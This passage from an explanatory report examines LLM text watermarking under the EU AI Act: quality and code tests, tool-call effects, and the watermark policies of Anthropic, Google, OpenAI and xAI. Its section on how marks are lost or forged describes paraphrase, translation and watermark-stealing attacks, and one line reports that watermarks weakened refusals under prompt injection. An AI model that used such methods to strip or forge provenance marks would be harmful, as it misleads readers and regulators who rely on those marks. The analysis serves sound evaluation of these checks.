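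Nemecek and colleagues set limits before the test on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The limit was 5% for perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model. Perplexity fell by 0.3% with the mark on both models, while changing the seed on Llama raised it by 1.5%. A language model also compared marked and unmarked answers without labels showing which were which. It rated most pairs as ties, and the marked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%, where 50% means no preference. The marked answers were as close in meaning to the unmarked ones as two unmarked answers were to each other.

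In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber objects on principle to a tool sacrificing "an iota of clarity" to hide clues in a text. No experiment can rule out a loss that small. On Gemma, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the change in perplexity runs from −2.2% to +1.6%.

But Gruber's objection holds only if the marked word tends to be worse than the one it replaces. In a distortion-free design, both words are random draws from the same probabilities, so on average the swap should improve a sentence as often as it spoils one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing. The measurements support the experts on distortion-free watermarks, but green lists do have a measurable downside in prose, usually a modest rise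 in perplexity.

### Tests on code

Nemecek and colleagues repeated the three-way comparison on 364 programming problems. Each model wrote ten programs per problem in each condition, and a program counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests. The table also shows how well their detector found the watermark.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
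| Correct programs, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Difference | +0.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens (1% false positives) | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens (1% false positives) | 59% | 56% |
| Separation of marked from unmarked prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of marked from unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The separation score is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen marked text higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

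On Gemma, the watermark had no measurable effect on correctness. On Llama, it probably did reduce correctness for this configuration, because the confidence interval excludes zero and changing the seed had no comparable effect. The interval extends slightly beyond the five-point loss that Nemecek and colleagues had allowed, so the experiment doesn't establish equivalence.

They conclude that the complaint about quality is largely disproportionate. That is a fair response to the claim that watermarking inevitably ruins code, but three points is still a lot for a developer, since it means about 31 more failures per 1,000 programs.

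The loss on Llama may be partly due to the particular key used. Programs repeat the same short sequences, such as the opening of a loop, so one key could favour the same mistake in many programs, while another might have raised Llama's score. Repeating the experiment with 20 different keys would help to show how much of the loss was due to the key.

Green lists are riskier for code. According to Nemecek and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found that programs failed more often when a distortion-based watermark was applied to every token. Most of the added failures disappeared when the researchers marked only high-entropy tokens. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* describes this entropy cutoff as too rigid and proposes using the programming language's grammar to filter out invalid tokens.

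### Why code carries so little of the watermark

Code is predictable because every use of a variable name such as `total_price` has to match, and syntax determines most of the brackets and colons. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the next token in code as nearly deterministic. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those versions apart.

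The programs were also short. On Gemma, fewer than one in 100 reached 200 tokens, and even at that length the detector missed most marked prose. A large software project would give a detector more text, but that text would still need to contain enough free choices. Anthropic expects some of those choices to be in comments, the notes programmers leave for one another, which anyone can delete without affecting the program.

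Tsur and colleagues designed two watermarks for predictable text, where the model has few choices for the next token, and report high detection accuracy with little loss of quality. The near-chance results on code therefore apply to SynthID-Text with a simple detector, and a better method might detect marked code more reliably.

Nemecek and colleagues see poor detection as the provider's problem because the provider must make its output detectable. They assume this duty covers code, but the Commission's guidelines exclude source code and comments integral to it. If the guidelines are right, watermarking a program gives xAI almost no legal benefit. xAI would then have good reason to turn the watermark off for code, but it hasn't said whether it does.

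### A tool call at the furniture shop

Suppose the shop in Ghent lets Grok rearrange deliveries. A customer writes that a table arrived scratched and asks for a replacement on 14 December. Grok calls the shop's delivery program with these arguments:

```json
{
  "order_id": "48213",
  "new_date": "2026-12-14",
  "notify": true,
  "message": "We're sorry your table arrived scratched. We'll bring you a new one on Monday."
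}
```

Nobody appears to have published a test of Grok's watermark on a call like this, so its effects have to be inferred from the published methods.

As with the shop's product descriptions, nearly all the watermark has to go into the free text, which here is the message. Grok could just as easily have written "replacement" there as "new one".

A detector can't reliably find the watermark in a message of, say, 20 tokens. If each token has a 65% chance of being green, a detector that wrongly flags fewer than 1% of unmarked texts would catch about 12% of such messages. The watermark can be even harder to detect in very short replies. The one that *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested on medical text leaves the first four tokens of every answer unmarked because there isn't yet enough preceding output to calculate from. Those four tokens were less than 1% of the tokens in the medical answers,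 but they would be most of a reply like "Yes, until 6 pm".

The risk to the order number depends on the watermarking method. Suppose Grok gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9% and one wrong digit the other 0.1%. A green list with δ = 2 that contains half the vocabulary raises the wrong digit's probability to 0.73% when only that digit is green. The average over all possible lists is about 0.24%. In 100,000 calls, the shop would get about 240 wrong digits at this position instead of 100. With Aaronson's method or a two-candidate tournament, the average would stay at 100.

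A schema controls the format of Grok's output, but it can't ensure that the values are correct. Many services enforce a schema by removing every token that would violate it before the sampler chooses. If xAI does this, no watermark can make Grok leave out a bracket or put a word where a number belongs. But the schema would still accept 48218 in place of 48213, because both are valid order numbers. With or without a watermark, the shop's program should check that the order belongs to the customer before it changes anything.

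Structured output sometimes contains values that could reasonably vary. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* illustrate structured output with a film title, "Star Wars", and a rating of 8.6. A user's question about "Star Wars" settles the title, but a model could easily assign similar probabilities to 8.6 and 8.7. The watermark could then affect which rating appears. This would hardly matter to someone reading about one film, but it could change the order of a list that software sorts by rating.

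A watermark could also make retries less useful. When a tool call fails, software often sends the same request again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of failing, both will fail about four times in 10,000. Under Aaronson's method with one fixed key, the second attempt would repeat the first exactly, so both would fail 200 times in 10,000. A developer can avoid most of the problem by including the error message in the second request, since this changes the prompt.

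The closest published evidence on tool calls is a September 2026 paper from Lasso Security, a company that sells security for AI agents. *The Provenance Tax* tests distortion-free SynthID-Text on six models. The watermark changed which tool calls were correct, and on some models it changed more behaviour than changing the temperature did. It also weakened refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The size of these effects depended on the model and the key.

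Lasso Security counts the results that differ between marked and unmarked runs, as well as comparing overall scores. For example, if a watermark breaks 40 of 1,000 tool calls and repairs another 40, the overall score stays the same although 80 results have changed. Such changes aren't necessarily harmful, because a new random seed also breaks some calls and repairs others. But they matter to a developer who has tested a workflow and expects it to keep working. They also fit the idea that Llama lost points partly because of the key.

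### How far the results apply to Grok

If xAI uses a distortion-free method, the results on prose are reassuring, and any average loss in code is likely to be small. If it uses a green list on every token, the SynthID-Text results give little reassurance, and Lee and colleagues' findings on code are more relevant. Knowing that xAI used SynthID-Text wouldn't establish that the watermark is distortion-free, because SynthID-Text also has a distortion-based configuration.

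Nemecek and colleagues also used different models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small and were already old at the time. If grok-4.7 concentrates its probability on fewer candidates for the next token, as larger models tend to, the watermark will have fewer chances to damage the output and will be harder to detect.

On the other hand, xAI sells grok-4.7 for long tasks, where small effects can add up. An agent that succeeds at each of 200 steps 99.9% of the time finishes the whole task 82% of the time. If a watermark lowered the success rate per step to 99.8%, the agent would finish only 67% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. An experiment with 3,640 short programs per condition couldn't reliably detect such a small change.

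The watermark can also affect a result through the model's reasoning. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* applied its watermark to the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. If xAI does the same, the watermark could influence whether Grok decides on a refund or a replacement before it writes the tool call. The call's arguments would look normal, and customers would find the influence hard to trace because the API returns grok-4.7's reasoning in encrypted form.

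*Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing compliance with Article 50, notes that a confidence interval for a benchmark average gives no guarantee about a later item. Even if the average result is good, a developer who sends 500 tool calls a day still has to guard against individual failures.

By early December 2026, no developer seemed to have publicly blamed broken Grok output on the watermark. This is only weak evidence that the watermark is harmless, because xAI's release notes, last updated on 13 November, don't mention it. A developer whose tool calls began to fail that week might well have blamed the model or the prompt.

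### How a developer could test Grok

A developer could run Nemecek and colleagues' comparison on Grok itself, because an administrator can switch the watermark off. Comparing replies from before and after 7 November would be less convincing, since xAI may have changed other things at the same time.

The administrator first needs a valid reason to opt out, such as using the model only for proofreading. Using it for code is a less certain reason, because Article 50(2) doesn't list code among its three exceptions. During the test, the team shouldn't use the model for text that needs a mark.

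The developer would then collect three sets of replies to the same tasks, one with the watermark on and two with it off. Comparing the two unmarked sets shows how much the results vary by chance. The model, prompts and other settings, including reasoning effort, should stay the same throughout. It would be best to switch the watermark on and off several times, in case xAI's service changes during the test. The developer should discard any reply in the marked set that lacks the `x-watermark` header and any reply in the unmarked sets that has it. These would include replies that xAI generated before a change of setting took effect.

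Scoring should be automatic where possible. The developer can run each program against its tests and compare each tool-call argument with the known correct value. Separate counts of the tasks the watermark broke and the tasks it repaired are useful, as is the difference between them.

The developer would need roughly 4,200 replies in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop from a success rate of about 60%. The replies should come from as many different tasks as possible, because a fixed key can make repeated replies to one prompt nearly identical. If each reply has 300 tokens, the three sets would cost about $23 at grok-4.7's standard output price, plus the prompts and any reasoning. Detecting a one-point drop would take about nine times as many replies.

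If the marked replies do worse, the result applies only to the model and tasks tested and the key xAI was using. That is enough for a developer to decide whether to use the opt-out or move a job to another model. If there is no clear difference, the developer can rule out a large loss but not a small one, and should repeat the test after moving to a new Grok model.

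## How the mark is lost or forged

If the furniture shop in Ghent pastes a product description from Grok into a web page, an email and a catalogue, all three copies carry the same watermark. The watermark is in the words and their order, so changing the font or file format doesn't affect it. Even if someone retyped the description from the printed catalogue, a detector would give it the same score.

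Copying only part of a text leaves less evidence of the watermark. If it is again a green-list watermark, with 65% green tokens where chance would give 50%, the full 200-token description scores 4.2 and half of it scores about 3.

The evidence also gets weaker when marked text is mixed with other writing. Suppose the shop's owner puts the description into a newsletter with 800 tokens of her own. The newsletter still has a surplus of 30 green tokens, but the typical chance variation rises from 7 to 16, so its score is 1.9, below the 2.33 needed for a 1% false-positive rate. A detector might find the description by scoring each passage separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that Claude's watermark may not survive in text "mixed into other writing".

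### Light editing

Replacing one word usually damages more than one token's worth of evidence. The detector uses the preceding tokens to work out which choices the key favoured, so a new word also spoils the test for the tokens that follow it. If each test depends on $h$ preceding tokens, a token still counts as evidence only when it and those $h$ tokens are all unchanged. When someone replaces a share $r$ of the tokens at random, the average surplus shrinks to

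$$(1-r)^{h+1}$$

of its original size. For a green list based on one preceding token, this is $(1-r)^2$. Li-Chen and Kim derive the same factor for ChainMark. SynthID-Text used four preceding tokens in Google's tests, which gives $(1-r)^5$.

Li-Chen and Kim calculate that ChainMark fails once about 29% of the tokens have changed, however long the text is. This is because they set the threshold halfway between the average scores of unmarked and marked text, and replacing 29% of the tokens halves the signal. With a threshold fixed at a 1% false-positive rate, the mark could survive more editing in a long text than in a short one.

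OpenAI tested whether its own watermark, textGrain, survives synonym substitution. In texts of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, its detector found the watermark 92% of the time before any editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. These results appear in 樊's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), which includes an interview with the OpenAI technical paper's first author, and in iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026). Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection figures use a target false-positive rate of 1%.

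The detection rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the signal was left. If the scores of marked texts follow a bell curve as wide as that of unmarked texts, detection rates of 92%, 66% and 17% imply average scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. The table compares these estimates with the formula.

| Words replaced | Signal left if tests use one preceding token | Signal left if tests use four | Signal left in OpenAI's test (estimate) | OpenAI's detection rate |
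|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 73% | 66% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 37% | 17% |

By this estimate, replacing one word in ten removed about a quarter of the signal, but the share of texts the detector missed rose from 8% to 34%. Many of the unedited texts had scored only a little above the threshold, so a small loss put them below it. Longer texts start further above the threshold. With an equally strong watermark, the detector should still find about 94% of 800-token texts after the 10% edit and 35% after the 25% edit.

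"Light editing" can mean very different things. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that watermarks like SynthID-Text largely survive light edits. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found that detection drops sharply even under light paraphrasing. Both findings are plausible, because correcting a few typos leaves long stretches of text intact, while even a gentle paraphrase changes something in most sentences. OpenAI's test is more useful than either description because OpenAI reported how many words changed.

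xAI appears to have published no comparable figures for Grok. If its watermark resembles textGrain, a customer's copy editor could weaken it considerably during an ordinary working day, without knowing it was there.

### Translation and rewriting

A Polish translation of an English text contains almost none of the original tokens, so the detector scores it much like unmarked text unless the translating model adds its own watermark. If the Ghent shop has Grok write its descriptions in English and then uses a translation service that adds no watermark, the Dutch and French versions will lose the mark even though nobody meant to hide anything.

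Translating a text into another language and back restores some of the original words. Li-Chen and Kim tried this with Chinese on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared ChainMark with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list and with a version that marks only high-entropy tokens. With the same share of tokens marked, ChainMark kept a true-positive rate of 72.8%, while detection of the other two fell below 20%.

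ChainMark was resilient, but its texts had roughly twice the perplexity of the other two. A company can gain some resistance to translation if it accepts worse prose, though its paying customers may not accept it. The 2025 paper on SynthID instead proposes tying part of the signal to the text's meaning, which a paraphrase changes less than the wording.

A full rewrite usually removes the watermark, even when it keeps many of the original words. Names, figures and technical terms are the most likely to survive because they have no good substitutes. For the same reason, the model had little choice when it wrote them, so they carried hardly any of the watermark.

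If a watermarked model rewrites the text, the text may lose one company's mark and gain another's. For example, if Claude rewords a long Grok text, xAI's detector will probably find nothing while Anthropic's finds Claude's watermark. The text can still be identified as AI-generated, but only by someone who tries the right detector. This is a practical reason for the common checking service that Puccetti and Nemecek and colleagues both want.

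### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

A better algorithm could make a watermark harder to remove. But Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without making the text substantially worse.

The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The attacker must also be able to make small changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good and that can lead, over many steps, from one good answer to practically any other. The attacker doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which watermarking method was used.

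In the proof, two good answers to a prompt are connected if one small change turns one into the other. After enough random steps between connected answers, the text has almost nothing to do with the watermarked answer it started from. Because the detector must have a low false-positive rate, it can flag only a small share of texts chosen without regard to the key. The final text is now such a text, so it is very unlikely to be flagged, although it is still a good answer.

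A company can't solve the problem of altered texts by making its detector accept weaker signs of the watermark. The detector would catch more of those texts, but it would also flag more of what people write themselves.

The second ability is the stronger assumption. If a prompt has only a few good answers, or if small changes can't connect them, an attacker can't get far from the original text. But a model with so few good answers also has little room to add a watermark. The assumption seems reasonable for an ordinary essay or product description. Zhang and colleagues also tested their argument on three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list, and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since 2023.

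Cryptographers have since designed watermarks that provably survive changes to a fixed share of the text, if the text has enough entropy throughout. These results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem applies when the attacker may change any amount of the text. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many people would bother to remove a watermark, so a regulator can't use it to predict how much watermarked text will lose its mark in practice.

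### Forged watermarks

A forger wants text that carries a company's watermark even though the company's model didn't write it. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that this was possible for several green-list methods that researchers had considered safe. The attack cost under $50, and its forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. It could also remove the watermarks.

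*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, counts a forgery as successful only if the text is of high quality and a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 mistakes it for watermarked text. The lab says nobody had previously studied the risk of forgery for SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude.

A low false-positive rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it limits only chance matches, and a forger matches the pattern on purpose. If an insulting letter scores 6 on xAI's detector, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence, but the score doesn't distinguish a letter Grok wrote from one in which someone imitated its watermark.

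Later designs offer some protection, but their guarantees can be narrow. Li-Chen and Kim prove that an attacker without the key can't predict how ChainMark will classify a token they haven't seen. Their proof excludes attackers who can use the language model. Anyone with an API account can use Grok, so a similar guarantee for its watermark would not cover attacks by xAI's customers.

If somebody attributed a forged text to Grok, xAI could search for it among any replies it still had. But failing to find the text wouldn't prove a forgery, because somebody might have edited a real reply.

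### Whether a removable watermark is useful

iMagazine compares OpenAI's watermark to a paper seal: it satisfies the regulator on paper, and anyone who wants to hide the use of AI can break it within seconds. That exaggerates what the synonym test showed. Changing 10% of the words in a 300-word text means changing about 30 words, and the detector still caught two thirds of those texts. To bring detection down to 17%, someone had to change about 75. But software can make such changes quickly, so iMagazine is right that the watermark won't stop a person who is determined to avoid it.

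Such a person may not even need to edit anything. In the blog entry *4th August 2024*, Willison (2024) argued that a determined cheat could simply choose one of the many models without a watermark, which made watermarking both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage for the company that adopted it. He cited an OpenAI survey from April 2023 in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The AI Act weakens his point about competition, because all providers on the EU market now have the same duty. His point about effectiveness still holds to some extent, since OpenAI's API leaves text unmarked by default and xAI lets customers opt out.

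People who run a model on their own computer can also generate text without a watermark, because the published methods discussed here work in the sampler, which they control. They have no general legal exemption, since the duty to mark also covers complete open-source systems, but text generated with the watermark turned off still carries no mark.

The usual defence of watermarks is that most people don't try to evade them. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, expects unscrupulous people to avoid watermarks and ordinary people to leave them in place, because the marks are automatic. She thinks watermarks will probably remain effective in general consumer and commercial use. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* also sets a modest goal, which is to make evasion harder so that most AI-generated content can be identified. It expects watermarks to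 be of limited use where the stakes are high.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much people edit the text, and neither side gives figures. Suppose 100 people each publish a 400-token text. If 80 paste it unchanged, 15 replace a tenth of the words with synonyms and 5 rewrite it completely, a detector with OpenAI's rates would catch about 84 of the texts. If only 20 paste it unchanged, 30 replace a tenth of the words and 50 rewrite it completely, the detector would catch about 39.

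There is some evidence that people want to remove watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool meant to remove Claude's watermark gained more than 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub within a week. But nobody had published evidence that the tool worked, and bookmarking it takes less effort than using it on every text.

The reply is probably stronger for the Grok API than for a chatbot. A student who pastes an essay from a chatbot has a motive to disguise it. The Ghent shop's software posts descriptions on its website automatically, and the shop has little reason to pay someone to reword them. A company that runs thousands of fake accounts also has a motive to disguise its text, and the watermark is least likely to catch it.

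Edwards also argues that ease of removal doesn't by itself put a provider in breach of the Act, since the law requires robustness only as far as technically feasible. The Transparency Code calls for signatories to defend against plausible real-world threats and recommends that they update their assessment of those threats often. xAI hasn't signed the Code, but a regulator could still ask which kinds of editing it has tested. A watermark that failed after someone corrected a few commas would be much harder to defend than one that failed after translation.

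How reliable a watermark has to be also depends on how the result will be used. A company enforcing an internal rule, for instance, may need less certainty than a court. A commenter on *Is text watermarking a lost cause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on their past analysis of audio watermarks and considers watermarking a lost cause analytically, but expects it to remain viable socially and legally for quite some time.

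Edwards expects lawyers to cite removal tools in court to cast doubt on watermarks as evidence. But she also thinks consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers would treat proof that someone used such a tool as "quite a smoking gun".

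## How Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same law

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Transparency Code, but they apply their watermarks differently. For a developer in the United States, Claude's replies carry a watermark, and Gemini's apparently do too. OpenAI watermarks replies only if the developer asks for it, while xAI watermarks Grok's replies unless the team's administrator has opted out.

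### Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide

Anthropic watermarks all text from its supported models with its version of Google's SynthID-Text, wherever it offers them. That includes the API, the Claude chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code and two other products, according to Anthropic's help page in early December 2026. It also includes Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. Anthropic offers no setting to turn the watermark off.

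Anthropic introduced its text watermark in stages. The Next Web gives 2 August as the start date, but Anthropic's 14 August announcement is about future models, and models already in use could still write unmarked text. Before 10 November, Anthropic's help page showed several older models without a text watermark. By early December, it listed 19 models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, all with one.

In six of the older models, temperature settings can still weaken the watermark, so someone who raises the temperature to get livelier slogans from Opus 4.5 may accidentally lose much of it. xAI requires an administrator to confirm that a legal exception applies before a customer can get a similar result.

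Anthropic has been slower to open its detector. In August it told Business Insider that it would release a free detection API that anyone could use to check a text, The Next Web reports. In early December the detector was still in private preview, and Anthropic promised only to widen access over time. Its help page gives no error rates for the detector.

### The reaction in August 2026

Objections to Claude's watermark came within a day. Gurley and Sinofsky complained about privacy and about who controls the detector. Others asked about writing that Claude had only helped with. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could put an AI signature on press releases that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up, translated or formatted. The Next Web reports that Simon Smith of the health agency Klick asked whether fixing the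 grammar alone would make a text look AI-written.

Anthropic says a grammar check leaves little text to watermark. That is reassuring for a press officer who uses Claude to correct punctuation, but it doesn't help if Claude translates the whole release into German.

The software trainer John Crickett asked whether a watermark in code could complicate a copyright claim, since an author may have to show human input. Anthropic says the watermark has no bearing on ownership or authorship. That is true of the watermark itself, but a lawyer could offer a detector's result as evidence that Claude wrote part of a program. Such an argument is less likely to succeed because the watermark's signal is weak in code.

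The technology site Ars Technica called Anthropic's approach "nuke it from orbit", according to The Next Web. It asked when a detector would be available, what tests showed about errors, and how marking everything fitted with the Act's exception for standard editing. Anthropic answered none of these questions in its first statement. In a post on 14 August, it confirmed that a detection API was coming and described where detection fails, but gave no figures.

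Some people defended the watermark. The developer Donn Felker pointed out that it could help AI companies avoid training new models on old models' output. This would work best for each company's own text, because Anthropic, for example, can recognise Claude's mark in a collection of web pages but not Grok's. Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company argued that readers should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's thinking, but a watermark is a poor guide to that, as the case of translation shows.

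xAI's announcement in November caused no comparable argument. Andrew Curran's reaction, which IT之家 quotes, was simply that almost every model now had a text watermark. There was also less to object to. xAI announced the watermark only for its API, whose customers are mostly developers, and gave them a way out. Anthropic had by then already answered the same questions in public.

### Google's corrected answer about the Gemini API

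Google began watermarking text years before the law required it. The Decoder reported that Google built SynthID-Text into the Gemini app and website in 2024 and released the technology as open source. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that Google had not shipped text marking for the European rules. Both reports can be true, because the watermark in Google's own app may not extend to API customers, and the Act also requires a means of detection.

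A developer asked about the API in the Google forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, citing Article 50(2) and two of Google's smaller models. A staff member first said the API's text carried no watermark, but later apologised and wrote, after checking with the team, that it does. The correction also covers text from Google AI Studio, where developers try out models, and from Antigravity, Google's programming tool.

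The correction is more credible than the first answer because its writer had checked with colleagues. But it is an undated forum post, and Google doesn't seem to have published a formal policy confirming it. A developer who read only the first answer might have paid for a second marking system or told a lawyer that the product's text was unmarked. A developer using Grok could have avoided that mistake by checking the `x-watermark` header.

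Google's public detector may not help with text either. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes SynthID as a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text, so news about a "SynthID detector" can be misleading. Google opened a SynthID detector to the public on 7 October. It covers content from four companies and bars bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). But *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a tool for images and videos. The open-source text detector is no substitute, because nobody outside Google has the key to Gemini's watermark.

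### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2022 but didn't release it. Willison's account of the company's customer survey suggests that one reason was fear of losing users to rivals that didn't watermark their text. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* gives two other reasons, that people could get around the watermark and that it could harm non-native English writers.

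OpenAI supported the Transparency Code, but the provenance work it described at the time was for images. According to The Next Web, when a reporter asked about text in August 2026, OpenAI referred to a support page that listed marking every kind of content as a goal for once standards had matured. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a text watermark.

The plan separates OpenAI's own products from its API. ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex were to start marking text for eligible users in the EU, on all plans, over the following weeks. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't explain who or what counts as eligible. Some coverage, such as Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026), went beyond text to include code, which the Commission's guidelines exclude from the duty.

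OpenAI's API customers in any country could turn on the watermark for selected models from the day of the announcement, but it is off by default. OpenAI said this lets customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". It was also working with cloud companies that resell its models.

OpenAI describes limiting its watermark to EU users as a way to learn from real use. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), wrote that the watermark was for EU users only "at first", but OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised to extend it to users elsewhere.

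### How textGrain limits the watermark

OpenAI calls its method textGrain. Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania and the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained it to 樊 with a simplified example. Without a watermark, a model would finish "The weather today is very ..." with "warm" half the time and "cold" the other half. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. But a company has to use a particular key, which favors one of the words.

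textGrain sets a budget for how much of the model's freedom this advantage may use up, and measures it as entropy. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy. A 70:30 choice has

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

so the watermark in Li's example has used up 0.12 bits. Aaronson's rule with one fixed key uses up the whole bit, which is why it gives the same word in all ten replies to a repeated prompt. Under a key that favours "warm", Li's version would give that word about seven times.

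The budget also determines how much text the detector needs. In 100 choices like this one, the favoured words would appear about 70 times instead of 50, which gives a z-score of 4. If OpenAI tilted the odds only to 60:40, each choice would use about 0.03 bits, but the detector would need 400 choices to reach the same score. Both cases use about 12 bits in total. A small budget therefore keeps repeated replies varied but makes short texts harder to detect.

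Real choices involve many more words, and textGrain distributes their probabilities using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. Li said earlier methods could also leave some randomness in place, but their strength settings didn't directly show how much randomness they used up. Mistral solves the same problem mainly by switching between sets of keys.

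Outside researchers have begun to study how to detect textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) examines whether the usual kind of detector for other watermarks, which adds up a score for every token, can still be the best possible.

OpenAI reports no practically significant loss in benchmark tests on its Astra model. Its detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, but did much worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase things. OpenAI also states that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures. However, Mistral published a comparison in which its own method caught more 256-token texts than either textGrain or SynthID-Text for the same loss of variety. Each company's comparison favours its own method, so an independent test on the same texts would be more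 convincing.

It is also unclear how well the watermark works across languages. Li told 樊 that the method should in theory work in any language, but that settings tuned for English can't simply be reused for Chinese, because the vocabulary and the statistics of word choice are different. The EU has 24 official languages. If OpenAI used its English settings for Finnish or Hungarian, the watermark could be weaker or make replies less varied in those languages. A single detection rate for the whole EU would not show differences between languages.

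### The risk to people who write in a second language

OpenAI was earlier concerned that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write English. The evidence of bias in style detectors doesn't show whether that concern is justified, because watermark detectors don't measure style.

A watermark could still affect these writers more, because they have more reason to let a model translate or rephrase their writing. Suppose two groups of 100 students all write their own essays. In the first group, 5 students have ChatGPT rewrite a 400-token passage in better English. In the second group, where most are writing in a second language, 40 do. A detector that catches 92% of such passages would flag about 5 students in the first group and 37 in the second. The detector would be right that ChatGPT rewrote those passages, but a teacher who took a flag as proof of cheating would wrongly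 accuse about eight times as many students in the second group.

False positive rates could also differ between the groups. If people writing in a second language rely more on a few stock phrases, a detector that counts every repetition could wrongly flag more of the essays they write without AI. A company could check this by running its detector on those essays, but no company or researcher appears to have published such a test.

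The size of the risk depends on who has a detector. Anthropic admits educational organisations to its preview, so a university could run students' essays through the detector. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and expert organisations, which makes it less likely that a teacher will accuse anyone based on a textGrain result. Li thinks that if OpenAI widens access, it should still limit how often people can use the detector and give them rules for interpreting the results. OpenAI has reason to be careful because it is starting in a region where English is a second language for most people who write it.

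### The four policies side by side

The dates in the table are those of the announcement, page or report behind each entry. Google's forum correction has no date.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Version of SynthID-Text (14 Aug 2026) | SynthID-Text (2024) | textGrain (5 Oct 2026) | Not named (early Dec 2026) |
| Regions | Worldwide (early Dec 2026) | No regional limit mentioned (undated post) | EU for ChatGPT and Codex, any country for the API (5 Oct 2026) | Worldwide (1 Nov 2026) |
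| Products | Chatbot, API, Claude Code, other apps and cloud partners (early Dec 2026) | Gemini app and website (2024); API, AI Studio and Antigravity (undated post) | ChatGPT, Codex and selected API models (5 Oct 2026) | Seven API models (1 Nov 2026) |
| API default | On (early Dec 2026) | On (undated post) | Off (5 Oct 2026) | On (from 7 Nov 2026) |
| Opt-out | None offered (early Dec 2026) | None mentioned (undated post) | API customers have to opt in; none mentioned for ChatGPT or Codex (5 Oct 2026) | By a team's administrator, for each model (1 Nov 2026) |
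| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations (early Dec 2026) | No public one found; public tool is for images and video (7 Oct 2026) | By application, case by case (5 Oct 2026) | By application (Nov 2026) |

All four policies serve ordinary readers poorly. Puccetti's study for the European Commission (2026) lists accessibility, meaning how easily people can check a text and correctly interpret the result, among the requirements of Articles 50(2) and 50(5). OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio, and Google lets anyone check images and video, but both place more restrictions on checking text. OpenAI says it does so because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit text.

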